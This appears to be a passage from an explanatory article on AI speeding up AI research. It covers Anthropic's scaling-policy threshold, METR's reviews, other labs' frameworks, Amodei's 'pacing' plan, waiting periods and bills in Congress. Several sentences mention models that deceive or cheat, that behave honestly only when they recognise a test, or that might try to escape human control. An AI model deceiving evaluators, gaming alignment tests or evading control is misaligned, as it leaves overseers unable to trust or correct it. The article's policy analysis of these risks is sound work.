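But safety has to keep up with capabilities. If AI makes capability research four times as fast and safety research twice as fast, safety researchers get more done each month than before, but only half as much as before for each step in capabilities. AI also helps most with work that a computer can check, and some of the central questions in safety can't be checked that way. For example, no automatic test can reliably distinguish an honest model from one that behaves honestly because it recognises the test.

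The slow stages of AI development, such as pretraining and building data centres, leave time to react, and a company can delay starting them. In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. But this protection is weaker against gains from post-training or better scaffolds, which a company can make much faster.

Some critics think the warnings mainly serve the companies. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that Anthropic's evidence, such as the amount of code AI writes, shows the technology is useful but gives little cause for concern.

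Anthropic has a conflict of interest, because it is warning the public about the same process that it is offering to investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's share-offering documents to mean that recursive self-improvement is its core business plan and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. But this conflict doesn't show that the process is safe.

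### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its main safety rules, includes a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic can meet it in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, under these conditions:

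- Progress is at least twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.
- Automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or chips.
- If the trend continues, it will probably lead to even greater acceleration.

For example, if the fastest earlier rate was 12 index points a year, the models would have to gain 24 points in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, since progress also depends on computing power.

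The threshold is an early warning about speed, so a company can cross it while its current models are still fairly safe. When METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, it agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it.

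METR had found a more basic problem in Anthropic's previous report, from February, which argued that the risk of its models automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of later evidence, but not with the argument. Anthropic had largely overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. It had also counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

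Anthropic's account changed quickly that autumn. In its first share-offering document, on October 26, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened at least once, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 5 METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and Cotra concluded that the company had already met the threshold. On November 9 Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

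Relying on expectations makes sense, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. But it also makes the decision hard to check. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for future models but could not publish them, because they were part of the evidence the company redacted. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company for such information.

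Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop training. The company plans to record all critical development work, use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by both staff and AI systems, and test its models' alignment more systematically. It would also publish reports for outsiders to review. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

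### Other companies' thresholds

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar thresholds. The table lists those in the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | Threshold for speed | Threshold for automation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the fastest earlier pace, plausibly because of AI | A model that could replace all its researchers and engineers |
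| OpenAI | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | An AI research scientist better than any person |
| Google DeepMind | Progress substantially faster than in the past | A model that could do all the work of any Google team improving AI |

OpenAI's speed threshold is much higher than Anthropic's, but reaching it has more severe consequences. A company that has doubled its pace would meet Anthropic's threshold and be far below OpenAI's. OpenAI said it would halt further development if it reached its own threshold, until it had worked out adequate safeguards. It also set a lower threshold, for a model as useful to each of its researchers as a very good mid-career engineer, and reaching that one requires stronger security.

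Google DeepMind's rules emphasise protecting model weights from theft. Since September 2025 they have also covered large-scale use of those models inside the company, where a self-improvement loop can run for months on models that the public never sees. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

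Companies judge for themselves whether they have reached any of these thresholds. The thresholds also differ enough that one company could declare an emergency while another, progressing just as fast, carried on as normal.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly, an approach many people now call "pacing". The blog Noahpinion describes the use of AI to design better AI as the biggest question in the pacing debate. Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about deception or cheating from the weaker models of that time. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

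His plan has three steps. First, companies let outside evaluators work on their premises with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what other companies did. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need the government's help, because an agreement among competitors to slow down can break antitrust law. The final step is to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, including China's.

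OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but is critical of the plan, because he thinks every part of it benefits Anthropic and that the company could drop any part that became inconvenient. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that banks accept supervisors because the law requires it and regulators can impose huge fines. He also expects the evaluators to end up applying for jobs at the company, because they would earn a fraction of what the people at the next desk earn.

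METR's experience partly supports him, since METR depends on Anthropic for access and one of its team members had received a job offer from the company. But METR said publicly that Anthropic might have crossed its threshold months before the company said it had. Outside evaluators can therefore be useful even though they have no legal powers and can't make a company act on their findings.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for an evaluator to test, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control. A model may do well on alignment tests because it learned to pass them in training. An evaluator can confirm that a company waited two months as promised, but can't confirm that the wait was long enough.

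Anthropic's lobbying made some supporters of regulation doubt its commitment. In October, *Politico* published a draft AI bill that the company had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bill already under discussion. He argued that the draft might even make the release of a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

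On November 30 Amodei announced stricter measures. Anthropic was postponing its next pretraining run and had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. A six-week delay is substantial if, as he says, the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

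### Waiting periods and speed limits

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on improving future ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He called the 14-day period an experiment that Anthropic might extend.

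The wait makes each generation of the loop take longer. If a generation now takes four months, a 14-day wait adds about 12 percent and a 90-day wait adds 75 percent. Progress would slow by less than that, because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait.

The wait would matter much more if the loop became very fast. Suppose AI could do everything else almost instantly, and each generation doubled algorithmic efficiency. A 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year, multiplying efficiency by about 67 million. A 90-day wait would allow four, multiplying it by 16. The 14-day wait would give society almost no time to adapt.

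Another proposal is to directly limit how fast capabilities grow. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that each company work out how fast it could safely advance with its current precautions, and commit to going no faster. The company could break this limit if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. This exception is understandable, and would be unnecessary if the limit applied to everyone, but it could make the limit useless if each company thinks its rivals are less cautious.

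A speed limit also requires a reliable way to measure speed. METR's estimates for Anthropic varied so widely that the same evidence could put a company with a legal limit of twice the old pace well within that limit or far over it. The company would also have an obvious reason to prefer the more favourable scale.

Generation times would be easier to check. Toby Ord has proposed that companies report them, which would require only dates, such as when a training run began and when researchers started using the new model. These reports would show whether the loop was speeding up, though not how much each generation had improved.

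### Bills in Congress

In his November essay, Amodei calls for a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. By early December, members of Congress had proposed three serious frontier AI bills, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones.

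Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The requirement might do little about a self-improvement loop, since a company can use a model for research without releasing it. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, deals with the loop most directly. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. However, most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 think it will probably arrive before those measures start.

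The White House is moving faster on safety audits. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside auditors.

Other legislators want a ban. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and it would pause advanced AI development. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026).

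### What would a ban cover?

A ban on superintelligence has to take effect before anyone builds it, so the law must describe warning signs. The ban will come too late if the abilities it lists are too advanced, but it will cover models that people already use if it lists abilities such as surpassing experts in mathematics or finding security flaws. In its headline, Reason makes the second objection to the bill by Sanders and Casar.

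Recursive self-improvement is even harder to define because AI companies use both broad and narrow definitions, as Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports. The broad definition counts any contribution by AI to improving models, so a ban based on it would cover ordinary practice throughout the industry, and perhaps a student who asks a chatbot to fix code that trains a model.

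The narrow definition, which counts only fully autonomous improvement, would be easy to evade. Anthropic said in September that Claude was leading 26 percent of its research and development on models, meaning it could do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Even if that figure reached 99 percent, the company could say that a person still approved each step. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the non-profit Future of Life Institute, calls fully autonomous self-improvement probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". But a ban on that alone would do little to prevent earlier stages, when people are still involved and progress might already be very fast.

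A law could instead limit the share of research that AI does, but companies would have to agree on how to measure it. A waiting period avoids some of these problems because it starts on a definite date. Someone still has to decide which models advance the frontier and what counts as research on future models. For example, when AlphaEvolve sped up a chip operation, it was improving ordinary software, but it also shortened Gemini's training.

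Enforcement would also be difficult, since most of the work happens inside companies, on their own computers. A US ban would not bind developers in China. Amodei opposes a complete halt partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he acknowledges that it would be hard to verify whether they were keeping to an agreement.
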